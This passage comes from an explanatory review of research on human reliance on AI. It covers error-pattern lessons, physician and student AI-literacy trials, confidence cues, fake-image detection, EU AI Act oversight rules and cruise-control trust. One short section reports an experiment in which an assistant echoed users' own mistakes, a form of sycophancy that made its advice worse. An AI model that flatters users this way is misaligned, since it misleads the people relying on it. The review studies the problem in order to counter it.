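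For one player, Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to reject small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that colour didn't matter. Players earned less when the failures needed two descriptions, such as "red squares, or small circles", than when they needed one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more features.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected players' choices. In versions where Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that matched a description and never on the others, players' choices improved steadily. In another version, where it failed on 85% of the matching objects and 15% of the rest, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

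The payments may explain part of this result. When Marvin failed on 15% of the other objects, accepting its judgement on them earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when it never failed on them, so a player who rejected everything gave up very little. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of their players to remove people who were not trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. Real models resemble the hardest version, since they make at least some errors on almost every kind of input.

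### Knowing the rule and not using it

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested whether a lesson could speed up this learning. They recruited 150 crowd workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The workers could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty of the workers first studied nine examples, each chosen to represent one topic. For each example, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two related cases, then wrote down a rule. Their rules stayed on screen during the test.

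The pattern was about as simple as possible, such as "the AI is good at soccer", but only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right rules. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people". On a scale from 0 to 100, the workers with the right rules scored 63 on the test and the other taught workers scored 54. But people who work out the right rules may also be more careful readers, so the lesson may not have caused the difference.

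As a whole, the taught workers scored 58.2, and an untaught group scored 57.6. This comparison favors the untaught workers, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the taught workers had only their rules to go by.

However, even workers with the right rules made little use of them when choosing which questions to hand over to the AI. The AI scored 53 on the questions they handed over, and would have scored about 47 if they had handed over every question or chosen at random. If they had followed the rules, they would have handed over only questions on topics where the AI was always right.

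People may forget to consult a rule when they need it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) therefore tested warnings that appeared on screen with each case they applied to, so participants didn't have to remember them. The 225 participants sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, labelled satellite images, or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the warnings. The AI was 95% accurate on most cases, but in each task it was only 40% accurate on one group of cases and 20% accurate on another.

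The warnings clearly helped in one of these six weak groups, which contained two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers identified these birds less accurately than people working alone, and the warnings removed this disadvantage. In the other five groups, the warnings made no reliable difference. Overall, people with warnings did better than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but they did not do reliably better on any task than people who saw only the AI's answers.

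The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and people who saw the warning knew this figure. Each review was either real or fake, so always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues think that people may not have known whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong. A warning that told people to choose the opposite answer would have been more useful than the accuracy figure.

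### One method, two results

The 2023 onboarding experiment used real models. Besides the traffic lights, it included multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU, on subjects from sociology to statistics. The language model GPT-3.5 answered each question and gave a one-sentence explanation.

| Share of right answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79% | 73% |
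| People alone | 79% | 53% |
| People with the model, no lesson | 77% | 75% |
| People with the model, after the lesson | 83% | 74% |
| People with the model, no lesson, advice on screen | 81% | 70% |

The lesson improved people's judgement of traffic lights by about five percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), and they also decided faster. It made no significant difference on the exam questions (p = 0.79). On-screen advice about whether to use the model did not reliably help with either task, and may have worsened answers to the exam questions.

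Everyone, including the people who had no lesson, first read a card with the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy in several categories. The experiment therefore tested what the lesson added to a written description. Some of the categories on the card were useless because people could recognise them only if they already knew the answer. For example, the model was right on only 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights, but someone who knows how many lights are in a photograph doesn't need the model.

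The traffic-light result is weaker evidence for teaching patterns than it seems. Another group practised with feedback on photographs chosen by different software, without seeing the descriptions, and scored 80%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not reliably better than no lesson, and conclude that the full lesson did more than make people familiar with the task. But the gap of about two points between the two lessons is not reliable either, so practice with feedback may have produced much of the benefit. When people who had taken the full lesson judged some photographs with the on-screen advice added, they scored only 80%.

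Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why the lesson failed with exam questions. The model had far more knowledge than the participants, and its one-sentence explanations often indicated that it could not answer, which warned even people who had not had the lesson. There may also have been too little room for the lesson to improve results.

### When is a pattern worth teaching?

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether to teach people about a group of cases:

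coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. One group of 90 questions, say on chemistry, contains 40 of the errors. The group's coverage, or share of all errors, is 40 ÷ 200 = 20%, and its error ratio, or wrong answers divided by right ones, is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. A lesson about a group can prevent few errors if coverage is low, and it mostly warns people about right answers if the error ratio is low.

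Advising people to avoid the model for chemistry helps only those who would be right more often than the model by themselves. The model is right on 50 of the 90 chemistry questions, or 55.6%. The participants in the MMLU experiment were right on 53% of the questions when they worked alone, so they would have answered fewer chemistry questions correctly by following this advice, unless they happened to be better at chemistry than at other subjects. In general, the break-even accuracy is 1 ÷ (1 + error ratio), where the error ratio is the model's wrong answers divided by its right ones. For people who are right 53% of the time, avoiding the model helps only if the error ratio is above about 0.9.

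Even a good lesson improves joint accuracy only slightly. Someone who is right on 70% of the 90 chemistry questions would get 63 right instead of 50, which raises accuracy across all 1,000 questions from 80% to 81.3%. Someone who got every chemistry question right would raise it by four percentage points, which is the coverage multiplied by the model's overall error rate. An experiment as precise as the one on exam questions could reliably detect only a difference of about seven points or more. Teaching several patterns could raise accuracy further, but people would have to learn them all.

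The rule also does little to improve sensitivity. A user who rejects only the chemistry answers accepts 750 of the 800 right answers (94%) and 160 of the 200 wrong ones (80%). That gives a d′ of about 0.7, slightly lower than the untrained user's in the earlier example. Even for someone who has learned the rule perfectly, a broad category like chemistry only roughly indicates which answers are wrong.

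Outside chemistry, the model is still wrong on 160 of 910 questions (18%), only slightly below its overall error rate of 20%. A learner who now trusts it on every other subject makes the same mistake as the drivers who thought they could safely look away in any situation not on a list of limitations.

If the learner has a textbook or another reliable source, advising her to check the model's chemistry answers would be more useful than advising her to avoid them. This advice works even for someone who knows no chemistry. She would find one error in every two or three chemistry answers she checked, compared with one in about six in other subjects.

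### Do such patterns exist, and can software find them?

The lesson on GPT-3.5 may have failed because the model's errors were too scattered to teach. To test this, Stringham and colleagues sorted questions by existing labels, such as the subject or the skill a problem requires. They considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one in three of its questions wrong. By the break-even rule, avoiding the model in such a group helps anyone who is right more than two-thirds of the time, and often people who are right less often.

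| Questions | Model | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, health subjects | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 37% |
| MMLU, maths subjects | GPT-3.5 | 5 (all of them) | 100% |
| School maths, 49 skills | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 38% |
| School maths, 49 skills | GPT-4o | 1 | 11% |

Teachable patterns therefore existed, at least for these models. But the 100% coverage for the maths subjects is of limited use, because if the model is unreliable in every subject, a user learns not to trust it with maths but not which maths answers to doubt. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, people would have only one pattern to learn, but it includes only a ninth of the errors. The researchers also excluded, as an outlier, one school skill on which accuracy was 0%. Unless the test was faulty, that skill would be the best one to teach, because the model always gets it wrong.

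Labels like these are rarely available for the questions people ask at work, so software has to find the patterns without them. Stringham and colleagues tested several methods and had a language model rate how well the descriptions they produced matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's. In their view, a description rated 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important.

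The simplest method was to show GPT-4o the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. This method's average rating was between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions, while the software from the 2023 onboarding experiment never averaged more than 3.25. For abstract algebra, the simple method produced a description mentioning field extensions and cyclic groups. The onboarding software produced one about complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which a learner could apply to almost any hard maths question.

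Poor descriptions may well have contributed to the original lesson's failure, but this test cannot show that they did. Stringham and colleagues adjusted the onboarding software to search for the model's errors, whereas in the original experiment it searched for cases where people should change how much they rely on the model. An error is not always such a case, because people have no reason to rely on a model less when it is wrong on a question that nobody else can answer either. The ratings also measure only whether the software found the known patterns. Software that found all of them along with several false ones would get a high rating, although the false ones would mislead learners.

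### Did the measure hide what people had learned?

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the original lesson had worked but that joint accuracy had not shown it, since people may know an answer is doubtful without being able to correct it. In their own user study, participants therefore said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain for each of 20 exam questions. They did not have to answer the questions themselves. They then learned the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again.

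The researchers first tried crowd workers, but many of them gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. They then recruited 20 people they knew, who were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 scored higher. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect (p = 0.0009). People without a graduate-level background in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and the others improved by 11 points.

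| Subject of the question | Right before the lesson | Right after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that matched no description | 0% | 63% |

People improved both on elementary mathematics, where the lesson told them to avoid the model, and on sociology, where it told them the model does well, so they did not simply become warier. But they applied some descriptions too widely. Stringham and colleagues think participants treated moral scenarios as a kind of sociology, and machine learning and statistics as the kind of maths that the model gets wrong. In moral scenarios, the number of times participants expected the model to fail dropped from 16 to 3.

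The study had no comparison group that went without the lesson, and all participants saw the same questions twice. The scoring is a bigger problem. In the caption to a screenshot of the test, the researchers write that they scored participants on whether they chose the correct options "based on the onboarding". This suggests that a high score meant agreeing with the lesson, whether or not the model got the question wrong.

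The right response to questions that matched no description was apparently "uncertain". People predictably scored 0% on these before the lesson, because they could not have known which questions it would leave out. The researchers had added five such questions to each set. If these five were among the 20, the rise from 0% to 63% on them added about 16 percentage points to the average score. The whole improvement was between 11 and 20 points, so these questions could account for most of it.

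The study is good evidence that people can learn such descriptions and apply them to questions, with some mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they became better at predicting the model's errors. It also cannot show that people in the original experiment learned something that measuring joint accuracy failed to detect, because the two experiments had very different participants and the new one did not measure joint accuracy. To settle that, researchers would need to have the same people take the lesson, predict the model's errors and answer the questions with its help, and then score the predictions against the model's actual answers. The 2021 results are a reason to expect that better measurement won't be enough, since workers who had written down the right rules still chose poorly when to hand over a question.

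### Stronger models

The lessons on exam questions concerned GPT-3.5, which is obsolete, and a list of one model's weak points may not apply to its successor. With newer tools, people also have to judge whole documents or drawings instead of single answers. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

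Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because such errors are surprising, but found no reliable difference. Bids fell less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, and cared only about average earnings, would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Participants had to write their own instructions, which may explain why bids were low even after one error, but does not fully explain why they fell by less than a quarter when there were five times as many errors.

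This experiment did not test teaching, and the average bid measures people's willingness to use a tool, not whether they know which diagrams it will get wrong. Anthis and colleagues call for experiments that vary how easy an error pattern is to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human factors, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

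"Avoid the model here" also becomes worse advice as models get stronger. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of questions overall and on 10% in its weakest subject. The error ratio in that subject is only 0.11, so avoiding the model helps only someone who is right more than 90% of the time without it. Most people who ask an AI model for help with a subject don't know the subject that well. Training for them should cover which answers to check and where to check them.

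## Does general education about AI protect people from its errors?

A list of one model's weak points can go out of date within months. General education could last longer, because it teaches what many AI models have in common, such as writing fluently whether or not the content is true. Educators call the result AI literacy, which usually covers knowing roughly how AI works, using it, judging its output and understanding the ethical questions it raises. This education protects people if it helps them catch more of a model's errors while still accepting its right answers.

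### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left the recommendations unaltered for the rest.

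The Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) described the scoring in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the registration it filed before the trial. Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each one, choosing the best and proposing next steps.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
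| Score for the top diagnosis alone | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

(The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they are not simply one score minus the other.)

These are averages over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. Use of the model was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

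Physicians with 20 hours of training were still vulnerable to bad advice, and their work got clearly worse, by 14 points, when the advice did. The trial cannot show whether the course made them less vulnerable, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 25.

The trial also had no group that worked without the model, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. Suppose physicians would score 65% on their own and 85% with a correct recommendation. A physician who ignored all three wrong recommendations would score 85% on three cases and 65% on the other three, an average of 75%. She would score ten points below a colleague who got only correct recommendations, even though she made no commission errors. Some of the real gap is probably due to this lack of correct advice, but the average scores don't show how much,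 or how much is due to physicians believing wrong advice.

The result may also not be specific to AI, because a senior colleague's mistaken opinion might have harmed the physicians' reasoning just as much. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same wrong recommendation and telling one that it came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from a colleague. If the source makes no difference, physicians need practice in checking any suggested diagnosis against the findings, and knowing how language models work will add little.

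### Does training help people use good advice?

The same group had earlier tested whether trained physicians benefit from access to the model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 physicians, 58 of whom completed it. Those who could consult GPT-4o as well as conventional resources scored 71.4%, and those with conventional resources alone scored 42.6%. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

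The trained physicians therefore left some of the model's help unused, perhaps because they rejected good advice or asked for it poorly. But in LUMS's account of the trial, physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed.

LUMS concludes that training in how to evaluate AI output is essential. That may be true, but this trial did not test it either. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required all participants to be trained, so the two groups differed only in their access to the model.

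An American trial is an imperfect substitute for the missing comparison. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a very similar experiment without an AI course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians who did not have it. Access to the model therefore closed about an eighth of that gap (2 of 16 points). The Pakistani physicians closed roughly 70% of theirs (27.5 of about 39 points, after statistical adjustment).

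Training could explain the difference, but so could other factors. The American physicians did much better than the Pakistani physicians when working without a model, so they had more reason to prefer their own judgement. The two groups also used different models, and the Pakistani physicians had 75 minutes, compared with 60 for the Americans. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to take the course before or after the test would show whether training was responsible. It would add little cost, since everyone would still get the training.

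The evidence on shorter teaching for medical students has the same gap. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Because every student attended the lecture, we can't tell whether it reduced the number whose rankings got worse.

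### A warning with each case

In their next trial, Qazi's group added something to the training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues:

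- A figure at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests.
- A traffic light and a percentage beside each recommendation indicated how likely it was to be right. LUMS's registration of the trial explains that three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each rated their confidence in the recommendation. If their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, the light was red. It was green only if all three were 100% confident, and orange in between.

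The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). These physicians had already been trained, so the course alone had evidently left room for improvement. The score also covered the three cases with correct recommendations, so if the cues led physicians to reject some good advice, the gains elsewhere outweighed that loss.

Every physician in the second group saw both cues, so the cues' effects cannot be separated. The accuracy figure might have made physicians check everything more carefully, the traffic light might have drawn their attention to the recommendations that were wrong, or the two might work only together. The light seems more likely to have had the larger effect, because it alone differed from case to case. Testing this would take four groups, shown neither cue, only the figure, only the light, or both. The accuracy figure also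 determined when the light turned red, which further complicates the design.

The planted errors may also make the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations and then had three models, including GPT-5.1 itself, rate their confidence in the altered text. A model can often spot an error that someone else has inserted. In a hospital, the model would make the errors itself and might well rate them with full confidence, and models from other companies may make some of the same errors. A green light beside a wrong recommendation could then do more harm than no light.

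### A short lesson that made students reject right answers

Measuring what a lesson adds requires a comparison with untrained people, and the early comparisons were encouraging. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested short lessons for people without a technical background. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite this study as showing that a brief text warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data significantly reduced over-reliance. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), however, notes that AI literacy lessons have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

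Puppart and Aru tried a similar text in Estonian schools, with real answers from ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 36 students in their last year of school to one of two texts. The control text described ChatGPT in general terms. The longer text also explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, its limits and risks, and how to write prompts and use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent about four minutes on it.

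The students then saw eight maths puzzles from a competition for 13- and 14-year-olds, each with ChatGPT's solution. Four were right, and four looked plausible but contained an error. The students decided whether to use each solution, and if they declined, they picked an answer themselves.

| | Control text | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
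| Sound decisions | 63% | 57% |
| Sensitivity (d′), from the pooled rates | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Response bias (c), from the pooled rates | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The drop in wrong solutions accepted is not statistically reliable, but the drop in right solutions accepted is. On these figures, the lesson made students more inclined to reject solutions and, if anything, worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. They were like the "merely warier" user in the invented example, but without her success in catching errors.

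The experiment had too few students to prove that the text was useless against wrong answers. The data are compatible with anything from 27 percentage points fewer wrong solutions accepted to 13 points more. The size of the harm is also uncertain and could be as small as two or three points. Puppart and Aru excluded five students for reading the literacy text in under 30 seconds but had no equivalent rule for the control text. Removing careless readers from only one group would normally make the literacy text look more effective, so the lack of a benefit is more disappointing.

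Catching an error also helped these students only a little. They rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options, so a student who rejected a right solution to work out the problem herself could no longer answer correctly, whereas at home she still could.

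Students who spent more time on a set of solutions rejected more of them, whether the solutions were right or wrong. The students had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but the text didn't explain how to find mistakes in a mathematical argument, which they found difficult.

### A workshop that taught students what to do next

French researchers had more success with a lesson that included practice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15. The students first learned how language models produce text and why the models make mistakes. They then worked in small groups, each with a goal and a draft prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

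Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts were well specified. The other half left out information the chatbot needed, so its answers to them tended to be generic or incomplete. Nobody told the students that the prompts differed in this way.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
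|---|---|---|
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted a vague prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Sensitivity to the difference between prompts (d′) | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop students turned down more of the vague prompts but used the good ones almost as often as the others did, so they were not just more suspicious. Their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on the quality of the prompt. However, the difference in d′ is not statistically reliable, so it is uncertain whether they had become better at recognising vague prompts. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly helped students act on doubts they already had.

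The results for students who wrote their own prompts support this. When untrained students replaced a good prompt, their answers scored about four points lower than when they kept it. Workshop students who replaced a good prompt lost nothing, so doubting a prompt is useful only to someone who can write a better one.

Asking a follow-up question is also easier than what the Estonian students needed to do. A student can see that an answer is vague without knowing the right one. Asking for more takes a few seconds, so she loses very little if the first answer was good. The main analysis covers follow-up questions only after vague prompts, so the workshop students may have asked more of them after other prompts too, but that would have been fairly harmless.

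The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the workshop students may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 students took the workshop but missed the test. The gain was small, about one point out of 20, on problems solved with the chatbot two days later. The workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources, so the results don't show whether its students would catch a false answer that was complete and confidently worded.

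### Errors the user put there

Chatbots tend to adapt their advice to what the user has already said, a form of sycophancy that is especially hard to counter with a general lesson about AI. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario, consulted an assistant and then gave a final ranking. People who started with a better ranking got better advice, and the more of a user's own mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse its advice was. An AI literacy lesson made no reliable difference to the accuracy of the final rankings.

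Comparing the assistant's answer with your own judgement, as people are usually advised to do, fails when the assistant has copied your mistake. The two will agree, and you will take the agreement as confirmation. It might be more useful to form an opinion first but not share it until the assistant has answered. A lesson could have people practise this, but the experiment did not test it.

### Training people to recognise AI-generated images

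Training people to spot AI-generated images raises the same problem as the Estonian lesson, because a person can catch every fake by calling every picture fake, including the real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) review several attempts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. In one, by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by five. Lessons for ordinary online workers and for people with an exceptional memory for faces also improved detection of fakes but reduced accuracy on real photographs. Bray and colleagues tested a written checklist without examples, which did not help significantly.

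Kamali and colleagues obtained a different result with 32 US government intelligence analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes showing them 50 generated and seven real images, pointing out signs of generation such as malformed hands, garbled lettering and mismatched shadows, and warning them not to rely on any single sign. The analysts' accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which they improved by 14 percentage points, so they cannot simply have become more suspicious.

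The interval around those 14 points runs from 0.7 to 27.7, so the true improvement on real photographs could be negligible. Half of the analysts saw one set of images before the training and the other set afterwards, while the rest saw them in the opposite order, which rules out easier later images as the explanation. But there was no untrained group, so the analysts may have improved through practice on the first 40 images.

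Still, the content of the lesson plausibly made the difference. Someone who knows which errors to look for in generated images has a reason to accept a photograph whose hands, lettering and shadows all look right, while someone who has learned only that fakes are everywhere does not. But the lesson is narrower than most AI literacy courses, and the signs it teaches will eventually become unreliable as image generators improve.

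### Feeling literate and behaving well

Most evaluations of AI education do not measure behaviour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, observe that the evidence for training educators rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They followed 87 educators through an online course and analysed more than 17,000 messages exchanged with the chatbots the educators built. Such messages are much closer to what people do at work.

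Self-reports can be badly misleading. The Estonian students who read the literacy text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they did not use it any better. Among the French students, ratings of their own dealings with AI had almost no correlation with their scores on the science problems (r = 0.01). In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model being trained and afterwards rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group did. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, possibly because both groups' lessons discussed AI's limitations.

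Surveys comparing people with more and less knowledge of AI have mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who were extremely familiar with it. But Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than others did. Neither result shows what effect a course would have, because people who choose to learn about AI differ in many other ways from those who don't.

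### What European law expects of AI literacy

The European Union has made AI education a legal matter. In the version of the AI Act adopted in 2024, three articles concern what people who work with AI should know:

- Article 4 requires companies and public bodies that provide or use AI systems to take measures so that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they can. The measures should take account of people's knowledge and experience and of the context in which they will use the system. This duty has applied since February 2025.
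- Article 14 concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design them so that a human overseer can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

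In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen these rules. Companies would no longer have their own duty under Article 4. Instead, the Commission and the member states would encourage them to promote AI literacy. The requirements for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, would start as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Organisations that have to comply should therefore check the current text and dates rather than rely on the 2024 version.

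Article 4 is vague enough to allow good or poor training. A company could comply with an hour of slides on how language models work, and its staff would probably say they felt better informed. Nothing in the Estonian experiment suggests that they would then catch more errors, and they might start to reject good answers. But the article's reference to context also gives a company grounds to run something closer to the French workshop, with practice on the kind of work its staff do. The proposed change would do little harm if most companies would have used slides, and more if the duty would have led them to organise practice.

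Article 14 is based on the assumption that awareness of automation bias helps people resist it. The evidence is mixed. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third among the students Skitka studied, but had no detectable effect on professional flight crews. The article's design requirements have better support. The physicians Qazi studied had already learned to evaluate AI output critically, and they still did better when the screen showed a specific warning beside each recommendation.

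Article 26 comes closest to what matters because it requires competence and the authority to act on it. But it does not define competence, and a certificate of attendance is poor evidence of it. An employer could find out more by giving overseers real cases, some with correct recommendations and some with wrong ones, and counting how many of each they accept. The physicians in Lahore all had the certificate, but such a test revealed a weakness that their training record did not show.

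## Do the effects last once people gain experience or the system changes?

A driver who learns the Ford's 65 mph rule in her first week can lose the benefit in several ways. She may forget the rule. She may remember it but stop believing it after hundreds of trips on which the car slowed for everything ahead. Or Ford may change the software so that the rule is no longer true. A reminder may be enough if she has forgotten, but it will do little if her own experience seems to contradict the rule, and after an update the reminder itself could be false.

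### Warnings that experience never confirms

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the effects of a description change once people use the system. In their simulator experiment, 51 drivers read a correct description, one that left out the real problems, or one that added invented problems, and then drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, explains that the researchers measured attention without asking questions by also giving drivers a visual task, which they assumed drivers would do less of when they expected trouble.

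| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Did less of the visual task when a real problem was likely |
| Real problems left out | Fell steadily | Held back only after meeting a problem for the first time |
| Invented problems added | Started lower, then rose | Already less watchful by the second drive |

In the two groups that had read a faulty description, drivers' mental models moved towards those of the correctly informed group as they gained experience. The group that had read nothing about the real problems learned about them by encountering them, although on a real road the first encounter could be a crash. The group that had read about invented problems rightly stopped believing in them. But a driver can't tell an invented limitation from a real one she hasn't encountered yet, because in both cases she has read a warning and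 seen nothing to support it.

Real limitations also dropped out of drivers' mental models in the on-road experiment by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Over ten drives in two months, the 15 drivers tended to lose the manual's warnings about problems they never encountered. Learning and trust levelled off after about 185 km, or three and a half hours of driving. The sample was small, and a driver who no longer agrees on a questionnaire that the system can miss a motorcycle may have either forgotten the warning or stopped believing it.

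### Why reliable automation makes this worse

Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the range of situations they have met, rather than by time or distance. Someone who has driven 20,000 km on quiet highways is still inexperienced by that measure. Drivers will also see fewer failures as the automation improves.

Suppose an owner makes 500 trips a year. If her cruise control fails to respond to a stopped vehicle on one trip in 50, she will see about ten failures a year and won't need a reminder. If it fails on one trip in 1,000, about 61% of owners will see no failure all year (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

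That quiet year is weak evidence against the warning. Say she was 90% sure at the start that the limitation was real. If it was, she had a 61% chance of an uneventful year, and if it wasn't, an uneventful year was certain. Her confidence should therefore fall to 0.9 × 0.61 ÷ (0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 1), or about 85%. Ten uneventful drives should hardly change it. If the limitations in the manual were that rare, the drivers who dropped them from their mental models after ten drives gave those drives far too much weight.

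However, even a driver who reasons perfectly will expect no failure on her next trip, and she will be right 999 times out of 1,000. That expectation probably affects where she looks more than what she thinks of the manual does. It may also explain why trust rose equally in the 2026 Japanese experiment whichever of the three briefings drivers received, since they all had the same uneventful drive.

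Rising trust may not do much harm by itself. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that among people who already used cruise control, mental models affected how they reacted to a failure, but trust did not. If that holds generally, refresher training should focus more on reminding operators of the system's limits than on lowering their trust.

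### What owners know after six months

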